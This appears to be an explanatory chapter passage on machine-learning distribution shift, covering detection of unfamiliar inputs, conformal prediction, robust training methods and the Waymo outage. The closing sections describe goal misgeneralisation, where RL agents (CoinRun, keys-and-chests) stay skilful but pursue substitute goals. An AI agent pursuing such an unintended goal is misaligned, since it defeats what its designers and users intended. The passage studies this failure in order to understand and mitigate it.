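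Some developers fit their detector to examples of out-of-distribution data, which can make its test score misleading. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, found that such detectors largely learn to recognise the particular dataset they were given. On CIFAR-100, a linear detector scored 94.5% on new images from a dataset it had been fitted to, but 74.7% on datasets it had never seen. A formula not fitted to any out-of-distribution data scored 80.8%, so fitting made detection of new datasets worse. On ImageNet, fitting helped slightly (91.7% against 89.1%). Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset, a common practice, did not inflate the scores.

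A detector can also score badly because the test is faulty. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) got an AUROC of 32.6% on a set of documents, far worse than guessing, but the supposedly new class had been in the training data. After the model was retrained without that class, the same kind of detector scored 91.1%.

A detector for an agent that acts continuously must also raise the alarm in time. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated lunar lander. Corrupted observations were easy to detect. For changes in how the lander responded to its controls, the strongest detector sacrificed some speed in raising the alarm.

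### Detecting novelty and predicting error

A model does not necessarily get unusual inputs wrong or familiar ones right. A classifier trained on photographs may recognise a chair in a painting but mislabel a blurred photograph of a familiar kind. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a model can reasonably have low confidence in any single label. When Li and colleagues tested how well confidence-based detectors could separate these ordinary photographs from out-of-distribution ones, the AUROC was only about 60%.

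A shift in the inputs can make a model less accurate even when detectors miss most of the shifted inputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested five fairly small and old models that process computer code, including CodeBERT and CodeT5. Changes to the syntactic structure of programs reduced classification accuracy by 12.6 to 15.7 percentage points on one Python dataset. Yet all nine detectors of unfamiliar inputs had an AUROC below 59% for this shift, averaged over the classification tasks. At a 5% false alarm rate, they caught between 7.4% and 10.6% of the changed programs.

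The average makes the mismatch look somewhat clearer than it is, because it includes datasets on which the shift did little harm to accuracy. On another Python dataset, accuracy even rose by one or two points. A detector that did not flag those inputs would have missed that they were new, but it would have been right not to warn of more errors.

In another task from the same study, models had to find code that matched a written description, and the researchers created a different shift by changing tokens such as variable names. A detector that used the relevance score of the best match had an AUROC of 87.3% and caught 62.9% of the changed cases at a 5% false alarm rate. The choice of signal mattered a great deal, since a detector based on the ranking's uncertainty had an AUROC of 49.3% on the same shift.

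For code search, the relevance score also happened to track how much each change hurt performance. The token changes reduced the quality of the search rankings by 12 to 41 points. Syntax changes moved it by little more than one point at most, and the relevance score barely reacted to them. A user would want this behaviour from a warning of errors, although a benchmark for novelty counts the missed syntax changes as failures.

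Developers can also try to predict a model's accuracy on a whole batch of new, unlabeled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. The methods worked for some shifts, such as artificial image corruptions, but not reliably across the range of real-world shifts.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. A common version works as follows:

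1. Train a classifier, and keep $n$ labelled examples out of training for calibration.
2. Give each calibration example a score, $r_i=1-p(y_i\mid x_i)$, which is high when the model gave the correct label a low probability.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$. Sort the scores and let $q$ be the one in position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest.
4. For a new input $x$, return every label whose score is no higher than $q$:

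$$C(x)=\{y:1-p(y\mid x)\le q\}$$

With 99 calibration examples and $\alpha=0.1$, $q$ is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. The guarantee is

$$P\big(y_{\text{new}}\in C(x_{\text{new}})\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

The argument assumes that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 examples is equally likely. Then, leaving ties aside, the new example's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a bad classifier returns larger sets.

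The guarantee holds only on average over all inputs. Suppose the cleaning robot's prediction sets contain the right answer for 92% of hard floors and 52% of carpets. If 95% of the floors in the calibration data are hard, the average is the promised 90%. In the building where 80% of the floors are carpeted, the average falls to 60%. The guarantee does not apply there because the new floors come from a different distribution, so their scores are no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores.

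When only $p(x)$ has changed, developers can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration examples of the kinds that have become more common. They must know how much more common each kind has become, and the calibration data must include every kind that can occur, so the method doesn't work when entirely new kinds of input appear.

The same ranking can set the threshold of an out-of-distribution detector. This limits the false alarm rate on ordinary inputs to a chosen level, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any inputs unlike the training data.

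### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm could offer that second guarantee after seeing only ordinary data. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), defines a domain $D$ as a mixture of ordinary and out-of-distribution data. Detection is learnable for a set of domains if some algorithm $A$ satisfies

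$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[R_D(A(S))-\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}R_D(h)\Big]\le\epsilon(n),\qquad \epsilon(n)\to 0$$

for every domain in the set. Here $S$ is a sample of $n$ ordinary examples, $R_D$ is the average loss, and $\mathcal H$ is the class of detectors from which the algorithm chooses. In words, with enough ordinary data the algorithm must come close to the best detector in its class, whatever the out-of-distribution data turn out to be.

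No algorithm can tell when an input is unlike its training data if every domain is possible. Ordinary and out-of-distribution data may overlap, so the same image could come from either. The best decision about that image then depends on how common out-of-distribution inputs are, and ordinary training data contain no information about that.

Fang and colleagues proved that, even without overlap, detection remains unlearnable if the class of detectors has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can divide into two groups in every possible way. The proof also assumes that some detectors accept infinitely many inputs as ordinary and that, for any input, the class contains a detector that rejects it. Most neural networks of a fixed size have a finite VC dimension. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension normally makes a problem learnable, but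 here the training data contain no examples of one of the two groups to be separated.

Out-of-distribution detection can be learnable when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are so many combinations of pixels that this helps little in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) found a more useful condition in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Detection becomes learnable if all out-of-distribution data lie more than some fixed distance $\tau$ from all ordinary data. They also confirmed that a lack of overlap between the two is not enough, even if the amount of data needed is allowed to differ from one domain to another.

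In that case, the detector can simply flag anything further than $\tau$ from every training example. It therefore never misses an out-of-distribution input, and its false alarms become rarer as more examples fill in the ordinary region. If that region also has a bounded size, one can say in advance how many examples are enough.

These theorems concern guarantees for every domain in a set, so they don't rule out detectors that work well on particular kinds of data. A detector's success depends largely on whether there is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the space where it measures distance. There was hardly any gap between dogs and cats, for example, in the features of the network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks.

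### What to do after an alarm

A system that flags an input as unfamiliar can decline to answer, ask a person or switch to a more cautious policy. If a wrong answer causes a known loss $C_e$ and declining causes a known loss $C_a$, the system should answer only when its probability of error is below $C_a/C_e$. For example, if a medical model's mistakes are 50 times as bad as a referral to a doctor, it should answer only when that probability is below 2%. This rule requires a trustworthy probability of error, which is hard to get for out-of-distribution inputs.

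A cautious policy must be safe in the new situation. The cleaning robot can usually stop and wait, but a car that stops in a junction may block an ambulance. Asking a person avoids the need to write a safe policy for every surprise, but it only works if somebody answers in time. Suppose a team can handle 100 requests an hour and normally gets 60. If an unusual event raises the rate to 300, after an hour 200 requests are waiting, and the last of them will wait two more hours. Staffing based on the average number of requests fails when one cause triggers many alarms at once.

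Something like this happened to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation that their choice is safe. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in these requests, which led to a backlog, and some of the delays added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

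Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Some cars blocked one another. According to an analysis from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

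The cars already had a rule for dark traffic lights, so the main problem was how they responded to uncertainty, rather than a failure to notice something unusual. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment and reports that they had worked in smaller outages. Its account does not include the number of requests, the waiting times or how often a person overruled the car's choice, so outsiders cannot judge how many of the checks prevented a mistake and how many only delayed traffic.

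Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests in the next power cut, provided the cars' own decisions are sound. It helps less with other kinds of city-wide surprise, when thousands of cars might again need answers at the same time.

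## Can training make a model hold up when the data change?

A warning and a fallback can limit the harm when a model receives unfamiliar data, but they leave the task undone. Developers would rather have a model that stays accurate after the shift. Training methods for this differ mainly in what developers must know about the new data in advance.

### Importance weighting

Suppose that 90% of the photographs used to train a car's vision system come from daytime and 10% from night, but the car will drive half the time in each. Importance weighting makes each training example count according to how much more common its kind will be in use:

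$$w(x)=\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

A day photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a night photograph gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted average loss on the training distribution then equals the loss in use:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)]=\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

As with reweighting in conformal prediction, only $p(x)$ may change, and the training data must include every kind of input that occurs in use. Developers who do not know the weights can estimate them from unlabelled data collected in use.

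Weighting makes the average less precise, because it then depends heavily on a few examples. A common measure of this cost is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With 900 day and 100 night photographs, the effective sample size is $1000^2/2778$, or 360, so the thousand weighted examples carry about as much information as 360 examples from the half-and-half mixture. If only 1% of the photographs came from night, each night photograph would need a weight of 50 and the effective size would drop to about 40. With no night photographs, the method fails because the night weight would require dividing by zero, and no weighting of daytime photographs can show a model what a pedestrian looks like in headlights.

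### Protecting the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) does not require developers to know how common each condition will be. They divide the training data into groups and minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $P_g$ for the distribution of group $g$. The average loss on any mixture of the groups cannot exceed the loss on the worst group, so if that loss is low, the average loss is also low whether a car drives at night half the time or all the time. This gives no guarantee for fog if no group contains fog. Every training example needs a group label, but the trained model does not need one in use.

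Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested the method on three datasets where a model could learn a shortcut. In Waterbirds, they pasted birds onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds appeared over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task was to recognise blond hair, and blond men were rare. In MultiNLI, the task was to judge how two sentences relate, and words such as "never" usually signalled a contradiction.

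| Dataset | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The group DRO results in the table depend on stopping training early. Under standard settings, the networks fitted almost every training example, so the loss was close to zero in every group and group DRO had little left to improve. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. Importance weights also have little effect in this case, because any weighted average of near-zero losses is near zero. When training stopped early, the networks could no longer fit every example, and the objective determined which groups they fitted. But with ordinary training on Waterbirds, early stopping reduced worst-group accuracy to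 6.7%.

### Looking for a rule that stays the same

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to handle shifts that go beyond the mixtures seen in training. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that learns to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", and so fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. The link between grass and cows varies between the countries, but the link between a cow's shape and the label does not. Shuffling the photographs together hides this difference, so developers must record where each example came from and keep the data in separate environments.

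IRM looks for features $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ that satisfy

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. Given the features, the same classifier must be the best possible one in every environment. This problem is hard to solve directly, so the practical version adds a penalty whenever rescaling the model's output would reduce the loss in some environment.

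A small example shows what the constraint does. Let $X_1$ influence $Y$, and let $Y$ influence $X_2$:

$$Y=X_1+\text{noise of variance }\sigma^2,\qquad X_2=Y+\text{noise of variance }1$$

The best prediction of $Y$ from both variables is $(X_1+\sigma^2X_2)/(1+\sigma^2)$. In an environment with $\sigma^2=10$, the weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ are 0.09 and 0.91. With $\sigma^2=20$, they are 0.05 and 0.95. Because no single pair of weights is best in both environments, IRM rejects the rule that uses both variables. It accepts the rule that uses $X_1$ alone, because the best prediction from $X_1$ is $X_1$ in every environment. If the instrument that measures $X_2$ later breaks and always reads a million, the rule that uses both variables becomes useless, but the rule that uses only $X_1$ still works.

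A model trained in the ordinary way on the pooled data would rely heavily on $X_2$. A model trained to minimise the worst environment's loss would too. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, this amounts to minimising a weighted average of the environments' losses.

### Ordinary training catches up

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of such methods, often using different networks and different ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms under equal conditions, training 45,900 networks in total. Its test suite, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. A model trains on all but one domain and is tested on the remaining one.

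Carefully tuned ordinary training averaged 67.0%, against 66.0% for IRM and 65.5% for group DRO. The best of the nine methods scored 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, regardless of how the researchers chose the settings. They credited the strong baseline to a larger network, random alterations of the training images and careful tuning, and acknowledged that some competing methods might also improve with these techniques.

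Group DRO's weak result on DomainBed is compatible with its success on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds training data included 56 examples of the worst-performing test group, while the DomainBed training data included none from the test domain.

IRM's results depended strongly on how developers chose its settings. One of the datasets, Coloured MNIST, contains handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label, but this link is reversed in one domain. When the researchers chose settings using held-back data from the training domains, IRM averaged 51.8% accuracy and ordinary training 52.0%. When they used labelled data from the test domain, IRM rose to 70.2% and ordinary training to 58.5%. IRM could find a more stable rule, but developers needed data from the new domain to identify the settings that produced it.

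*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports results separately for the domain with the reversed colours. Ordinary training scored 21.1% there, IRM 21.5% and group DRO 21.2%, all far below chance. The paper's own method scored 59.9%.

### What the training environments cannot show

Suppose that every cow in every training environment stands on grass and every camel on sand. One model classifies the animal by its shape, and another uses only the ground. They give the same answers on every training image, so any objective calculated from those answers, including average loss, worst-group loss and the IRM penalty, has the same value for both. A learning algorithm may happen to favour shape, but we could not confirm from these data that shape is the right feature. Statisticians call this a failure of identification. A few labelled photographs of cows on beaches would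 be enough to distinguish the two models.

A model can still rely on a feature that varies between environments if there are too few environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model with stable features and $d_e$ unstable ones, assuming unlimited data from each environment. In the linear case, IRM finds the right rule only if the number of environments is greater than $d_e$. If it takes 100 numbers to describe the background, developers need at least 101 environments. With fewer, a classifier that uses only the background can have a lower training loss than the right classifier.

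Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a non-linear predictor that almost satisfies IRM's objective and behaves almost perfectly in the training environments. In sufficiently different environments, it makes nearly the same predictions as a model trained in the ordinary way. Its accuracy is close to zero where the unstable features' link to the label is reversed. The proof shows that IRM permits such a predictor, though training would not necessarily find it.

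A test on drug molecules fits this argument. In *Beyond Scaffold Splits*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict six properties, such as solubility and liver toxicity, and tested them on the molecules that were chemically most remote and had the fewest close neighbours. Across the six tasks, the error was a median of 87% higher than with a more usual split of the same size, which separates molecules by ring structure. They then tried four robust training objectives, including one that protects the worst group and one designed for this problem. On average, each changed the error by less than half a percent, and every uncertainty interval included zero.

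Zheng and colleagues used fixed settings for these objectives, so better-tuned versions might help more. But the objectives protected groups of training molecules, and the test molecules fell outside those groups. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the missing data were a more basic problem than the choice of objective.

The worst case was predicting whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain, where the AUC fell from 0.879 to 0.409, worse than guessing. From the least remote fifth of the held-out molecules to the most remote, the share that could pass fell from 65% to 14%, while the model's average predicted probability rose from 0.71 to 0.91. Reweighting the test results to correct for the changed share left the AUC at 0.409, because the model had ranked the molecules in the wrong order. A different kind of network, which reads the molecule's structure directly, raised the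 AUC to 0.659, still far below its 0.888 on the usual split.

### Varying the simulator

Developers who train an agent in a simulator can make features vary on purpose. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new properties $\xi$, such as friction, weight or lighting, at the start of each episode from a range $q$ that the developers choose. The agent learns a policy $\pi$ with a high average reward $J$ over that range:

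$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim q}[J(\pi,\xi)]$$

Suppose a robot arm learns in simulation to push a block across a table. If the simulated friction is always the same, the arm can learn one exact push, which sends the block off a more slippery real table. If the simulated friction varies, one exact push doesn't earn much reward, so the arm may learn to push gently and correct its movement as it goes. A policy with memory can also estimate the friction from the first push and adjust the second.

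Domain randomisation works only if the simulator varies the conditions that matter. If a cable drags on the real arm but is missing from the simulator, its drag never varies in training, so the identification problem returns. A very wide range of conditions can produce an overcautious policy, and a policy that performs well on average over the range may still fail disastrously under rare conditions. Domain randomisation also removes the shift more than it teaches an agent to cope with surprises, which is why lava world's designers avoided it.

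Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe random changes to training images as a way of removing features. If training randomly alters the colours, a classifier learns not to depend on colour. That helps if colour is a shortcut that fails when the data change, but it can hurt if colour distinguishes ripe fruit from unripe fruit.

### Accuracy on the line

A model may do better on shifted data simply because it is a better model overall. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore separated robustness from ordinary accuracy. They plotted each model's accuracy on ImageNet against its accuracy on a shifted test set and fitted a line to the standard models. A model's effective robustness is its height above the line:

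$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ and $\text{acc}_2$ are the accuracies before and after the shift, and $\beta$ gives the accuracy that the line predicts. If models that score 75% on ImageNet usually score 63% after the shift, one of them that scores 69% after the shift has an effective robustness of 6 points.

Across 204 ImageNet models, only training on larger and more varied data gave effective robustness on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On shifts between datasets, one model trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points, while another trained on 300 million images lost 0.23.

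Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found similar linear relationships between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data for many other shifts. They used more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to large networks. With suitably rescaled axes, accuracy on ImageNet explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure. Longer training, different settings and more data of the same kind moved a model along the line, but not above it. Improving accuracy on the original data therefore reliably improved accuracy after these shifts, but left most of the gap between the two.

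A model's accuracy on data like its training data does not always predict its accuracy on different data. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at a new one. Accuracy at the training hospitals was therefore almost no help in choosing a model for the new hospital.

### What CLIP's varied data changed

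OpenAI's CLIP was much more accurate on shifted data than other models with similar ImageNet accuracy. It learned from 400 million images and their captions from the web. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a short text for each class and chooses the best match, so it needs no labelled ImageNet examples. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that it reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. On ImageNetV2, CLIP models lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models.

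CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so it was unclear which difference explained its success. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested the possible causes separately. They recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained one model on the captions and another on the class labels of the same images. The model trained on captions was no more robust than usual. On a more varied collection of web images, a training method with no language model matched the accuracy of CLIP's method. They concluded that the variety of the images caused nearly all of the gain. Captions helped indirectly, by making it possible to train on varied images that nobody had sorted into classes.

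Later training can undo part of the gain in robustness. When CLIP's developers fitted a classifier to its features using ImageNet's labels, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that fine-tuned CLIP models were less robust than the originals, but still clearly more robust than models trained only on ImageNet.

Training on varied data may help mainly by making fewer inputs unfamiliar. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) attributes most of CLIP's success on sketches and other artistic renditions to having such images in its training data. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) also found that training on a variety of visual styles was critical for generalization. Copies of the test images do not explain CLIP's success, since its developers found a median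 overlap of 2.2% between test sets and training data, with little effect on accuracy.

CLIP did much worse on images that were truly new to it. Its training data contained almost no images similar to MNIST's handwritten digits, and it classified only 88% of the digits correctly, fewer than a simple linear classifier working from the raw pixels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* calls it naive to assume that training on enough varied data makes everything "effectively in-distribution".

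### Do larger models help?

The effect of size is harder to isolate because larger models often also have different designs and training data. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve models of about 80 million to more than a billion parameters, all trained on tissue images. They froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its features. Robustness to blur, stain changes and other alterations improved somewhat with size up to roughly 300 to 600 million parameters, then levelled off.

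The researchers created a larger shift by grouping similar images and holding out whole groups. The average drop in AUC ranged from 0.02 to 0.23 across datasets. The better medium-sized and large models lost about 0.07, while some smaller models and older convolutional networks lost up to 0.36. The specialised models were therefore more robust than the older networks, but the largest had no clear advantage over the medium-sized ones. This does not prove that size alone has stopped helping, because the twelve models were not all trained on the same data. The results also come from small image patches, not whole diagnoses.

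Tabular foundation models are networks that take a labelled table as input and predict the labels of new rows without further training. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on predicting loan repayment, voter turnout and lead in children's blood. AUC fell by between 0.003 and 0.060 after the shift. Models that did better on familiar data also tended to do better on shifted data, and none showed inherent robustness to shift.

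Models that Loza and colleagues classed as pretrained on real tables had an average loss of 0.019, against 0.012 for those pretrained on artificial ones. This is weak evidence about pretraining, because the first group includes a model that they describe as trained on artificial tables. They also report that every model got worse, but their results include a few small improvements. The losses were modest, but three datasets are too few to show how common larger losses are.

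### Learning from the new setting

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is in use, without new labels. Suppose the cleaning robot computes a score that averages 4 for hard floors and 8 for carpets, and classifies anything above 6 as carpet. A darker camera reduces every score by 3, so the averages become 1 and 5 and the robot classifies nearly everything as hard floor. If the floors are still half hard and half carpet, the overall average score has fallen from 6 to 3. The robot can measure that fall without labels and lower its threshold by the same amount.

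The correction assumes that the mix of floors has not changed. In a building where every floor has carpet, the average score with the original camera is 8. The robot would move its threshold to 8 and misjudge about half the carpets, when it would have judged them all correctly without adapting. Other methods adjust the model to make its predictions more confident, which can make mistakes worse if the model starts out confidently wrong. Adapting without labels also can't reveal that the right answer for a given input has changed.

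A few labels from the new setting make the problem much easier, as ten examples of each class did for the detectors of AI-written text. *Learning the Pareto Frontier of Predictive Models under Distribution Shift* (Dong, Zhao and Lu, 2026) proposes Frontier Learning, a way to use such labels. Developers collect several models, some trained elsewhere, some fine-tuned on the new data and some trained only on it. They join the models' internal features, or only their predictions where the features are unavailable. A simple classifier then learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each part.

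Frontier Learning correctly classified 69.55% of paintings of 345 kinds of object, compared with 68.17% for the best single model, which had trained directly on paintings. The improvement was small but well above the variation between runs. In a second test, models predicted deaths in a cardiac intensive care unit from hospital discharge summaries. Frontier Learning improved the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to rare events, from 0.649 to 0.664. That difference was smaller than the variation between runs, and the ordinary AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.945. Doctors write discharge summaries at the end of a stay, so this is a better test of transfer between hospital units than of early warning.

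The largest gain, an 89% reduction in error, came from a simulation in which the source model used half of the input variables and the models trained on target data used the other half. Combining them added information that each lacked. Dong and colleagues expect less benefit when the candidate models are very similar. Their guarantee that the combination is at least as good as each candidate applies only to the labelled examples used to fit it, so developers still need separate test data from the new setting.

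## Why can an agent keep its skills and still pursue the wrong goal?

When conditions change, a model usually gets worse at its task, but an agent can also stay skilful and do the wrong thing. Suppose the cleaning robot earned its reward by emptying bins, in offices where the bin always stood by the door. In a new office with the bin in a far corner, it might crash into unfamiliar chairs, which would be a loss of capability. Or it might steer around the chairs, arrive at the door and stop there. This second failure is called goal misgeneralisation, because the robot still moves well but heads for the wrong thing.

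### CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues compared the two failures in CoinRun, a video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. Changing the picture's contrast made the agent incompetent. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still played well but pursued the wrong goal.

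An earlier version of the paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), describes the coin experiment in detail. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The layouts varied, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. In the test, the researchers put the coin at a random place the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, though it sometimes ran into the coin by accident.

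Koch and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the time, and tested them all with the coin placed at random. They counted separately how often an agent died or got stuck, and how often it missed the coin but reached the end. The second outcome became less common as random placement in training increased. They plotted these rates but did not give the numbers.

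A rough calculation suggests why moving the coin in only a few training levels might not be enough to teach an agent to pursue it. Suppose a coin is worth 1 point, and an agent that always runs to the end misses half of the randomly placed coins. If 2% of training levels have random coins, the agent loses 0.01 points per level on average. At 11%, it loses 0.055. Training favours going for the coin in both cases, but only weakly at 2% because the difference in reward is so small.

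Koch and colleagues define an agent as having a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict its behaviour. The CoinRun agent meets this definition, because describing it as trying to reach the end of the level helps to predict what it does in layouts it has never seen. The definition does not require the network to contain an explicit representation of the goal.

Some researchers argue that a competent agent with the wrong goal is potentially more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. This somewhat understates the danger of incompetence, since a car that fails to brake can also kill people. But more skill generally makes such accidents rarer, while it makes an agent with a harmful goal more effective.

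### Why a correct reward is not enough

Let $R$ be a reward for reaching the coin and $R'$ a reward for reaching the end of the level. On every training level the two are equal, so for every policy $\pi$

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[R(\pi)]=\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[R'(\pi)]$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution of training levels. An algorithm that learns only from the reward makes the same updates whichever of the two the designers intended. This is the identification problem of the cows that always stood on grass, with goals in place of labels. It doesn't help that $R$ would give the right answer on a level with a moved coin, because the agent never receives a reward from such a level.

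Which of the two goals the agent learns then depends on the biases of the network and the learning algorithm. Koch and colleagues suggest that training tends to favour a substitute goal that is rewarded more often, easier to predict or simpler than the real one, as moving right is simpler than finding a coin.

The substitute goal does not have to match the reward perfectly. In another experiment, an agent collected keys to open chests and earned a reward for each chest it opened. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, though half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

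### Newer experiments

The CoinRun experiments showed that the failure can happen, but did not measure how often it happens in tasks that matter. More recent work has tried to predict which goal an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied 108 agents trained in small mazes to reach one object, such as a red cross. They then trained 96 of these agents with another goal object. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

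Nothing in training had taught the agents how to choose, so they might have behaved erratically. Instead, a single score $s$ for each object predicted most of an agent's choices:

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

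Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour. Koch and colleagues found the opposite in 2021, when an agent trained to reach a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. The two studies used different networks and pictures, so their results don't contradict each other, but a designer could not safely apply a rule about shape and colour from one study to the other.

Agents also tended to keep goals from the first stage of training through the second. If the two training objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring would value rings less than one trained on a blue cross and then a red ring. Two agents can therefore finish training on the same task, with the same correct reward, but behave differently when something changes. Brown and Young built a simple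 model that predicted an agent's choices from its training history, including for kinds of training not used to fit the model.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes an alternative to maximising the average reward, as domain randomisation does. Training would instead minimise the largest regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward on a level $e$ and the reward the agent gets:

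$$\min_\pi\max_e\,[J^*(e)-J(\pi,e)]$$

If one level in a thousand has the coin somewhere other than the end, an agent that runs past it loses at most a thousandth of its average reward, but its regret on that level is as large as it can be. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret.

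In grid worlds, domain randomisation produced goal misgeneralisation. Regret-based training methods were more robust, but they did not always find the policy expected in theory. They also need at least one level where the intended goal and the wrong goal require different behaviour. If the coin lies at the end of every level the designers can generate, running to the end and going for the coin have the same regret.

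### Is this a robustness problem or a specification problem?

CoinRun is a robustness problem by the gridworlds definition, because the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. Koch and colleagues also distinguish it from a faulty reward because an agent that exploits a faulty reward scores highly on that reward, as in the boat race, while the CoinRun agent scores poorly on the reward it was trained with.

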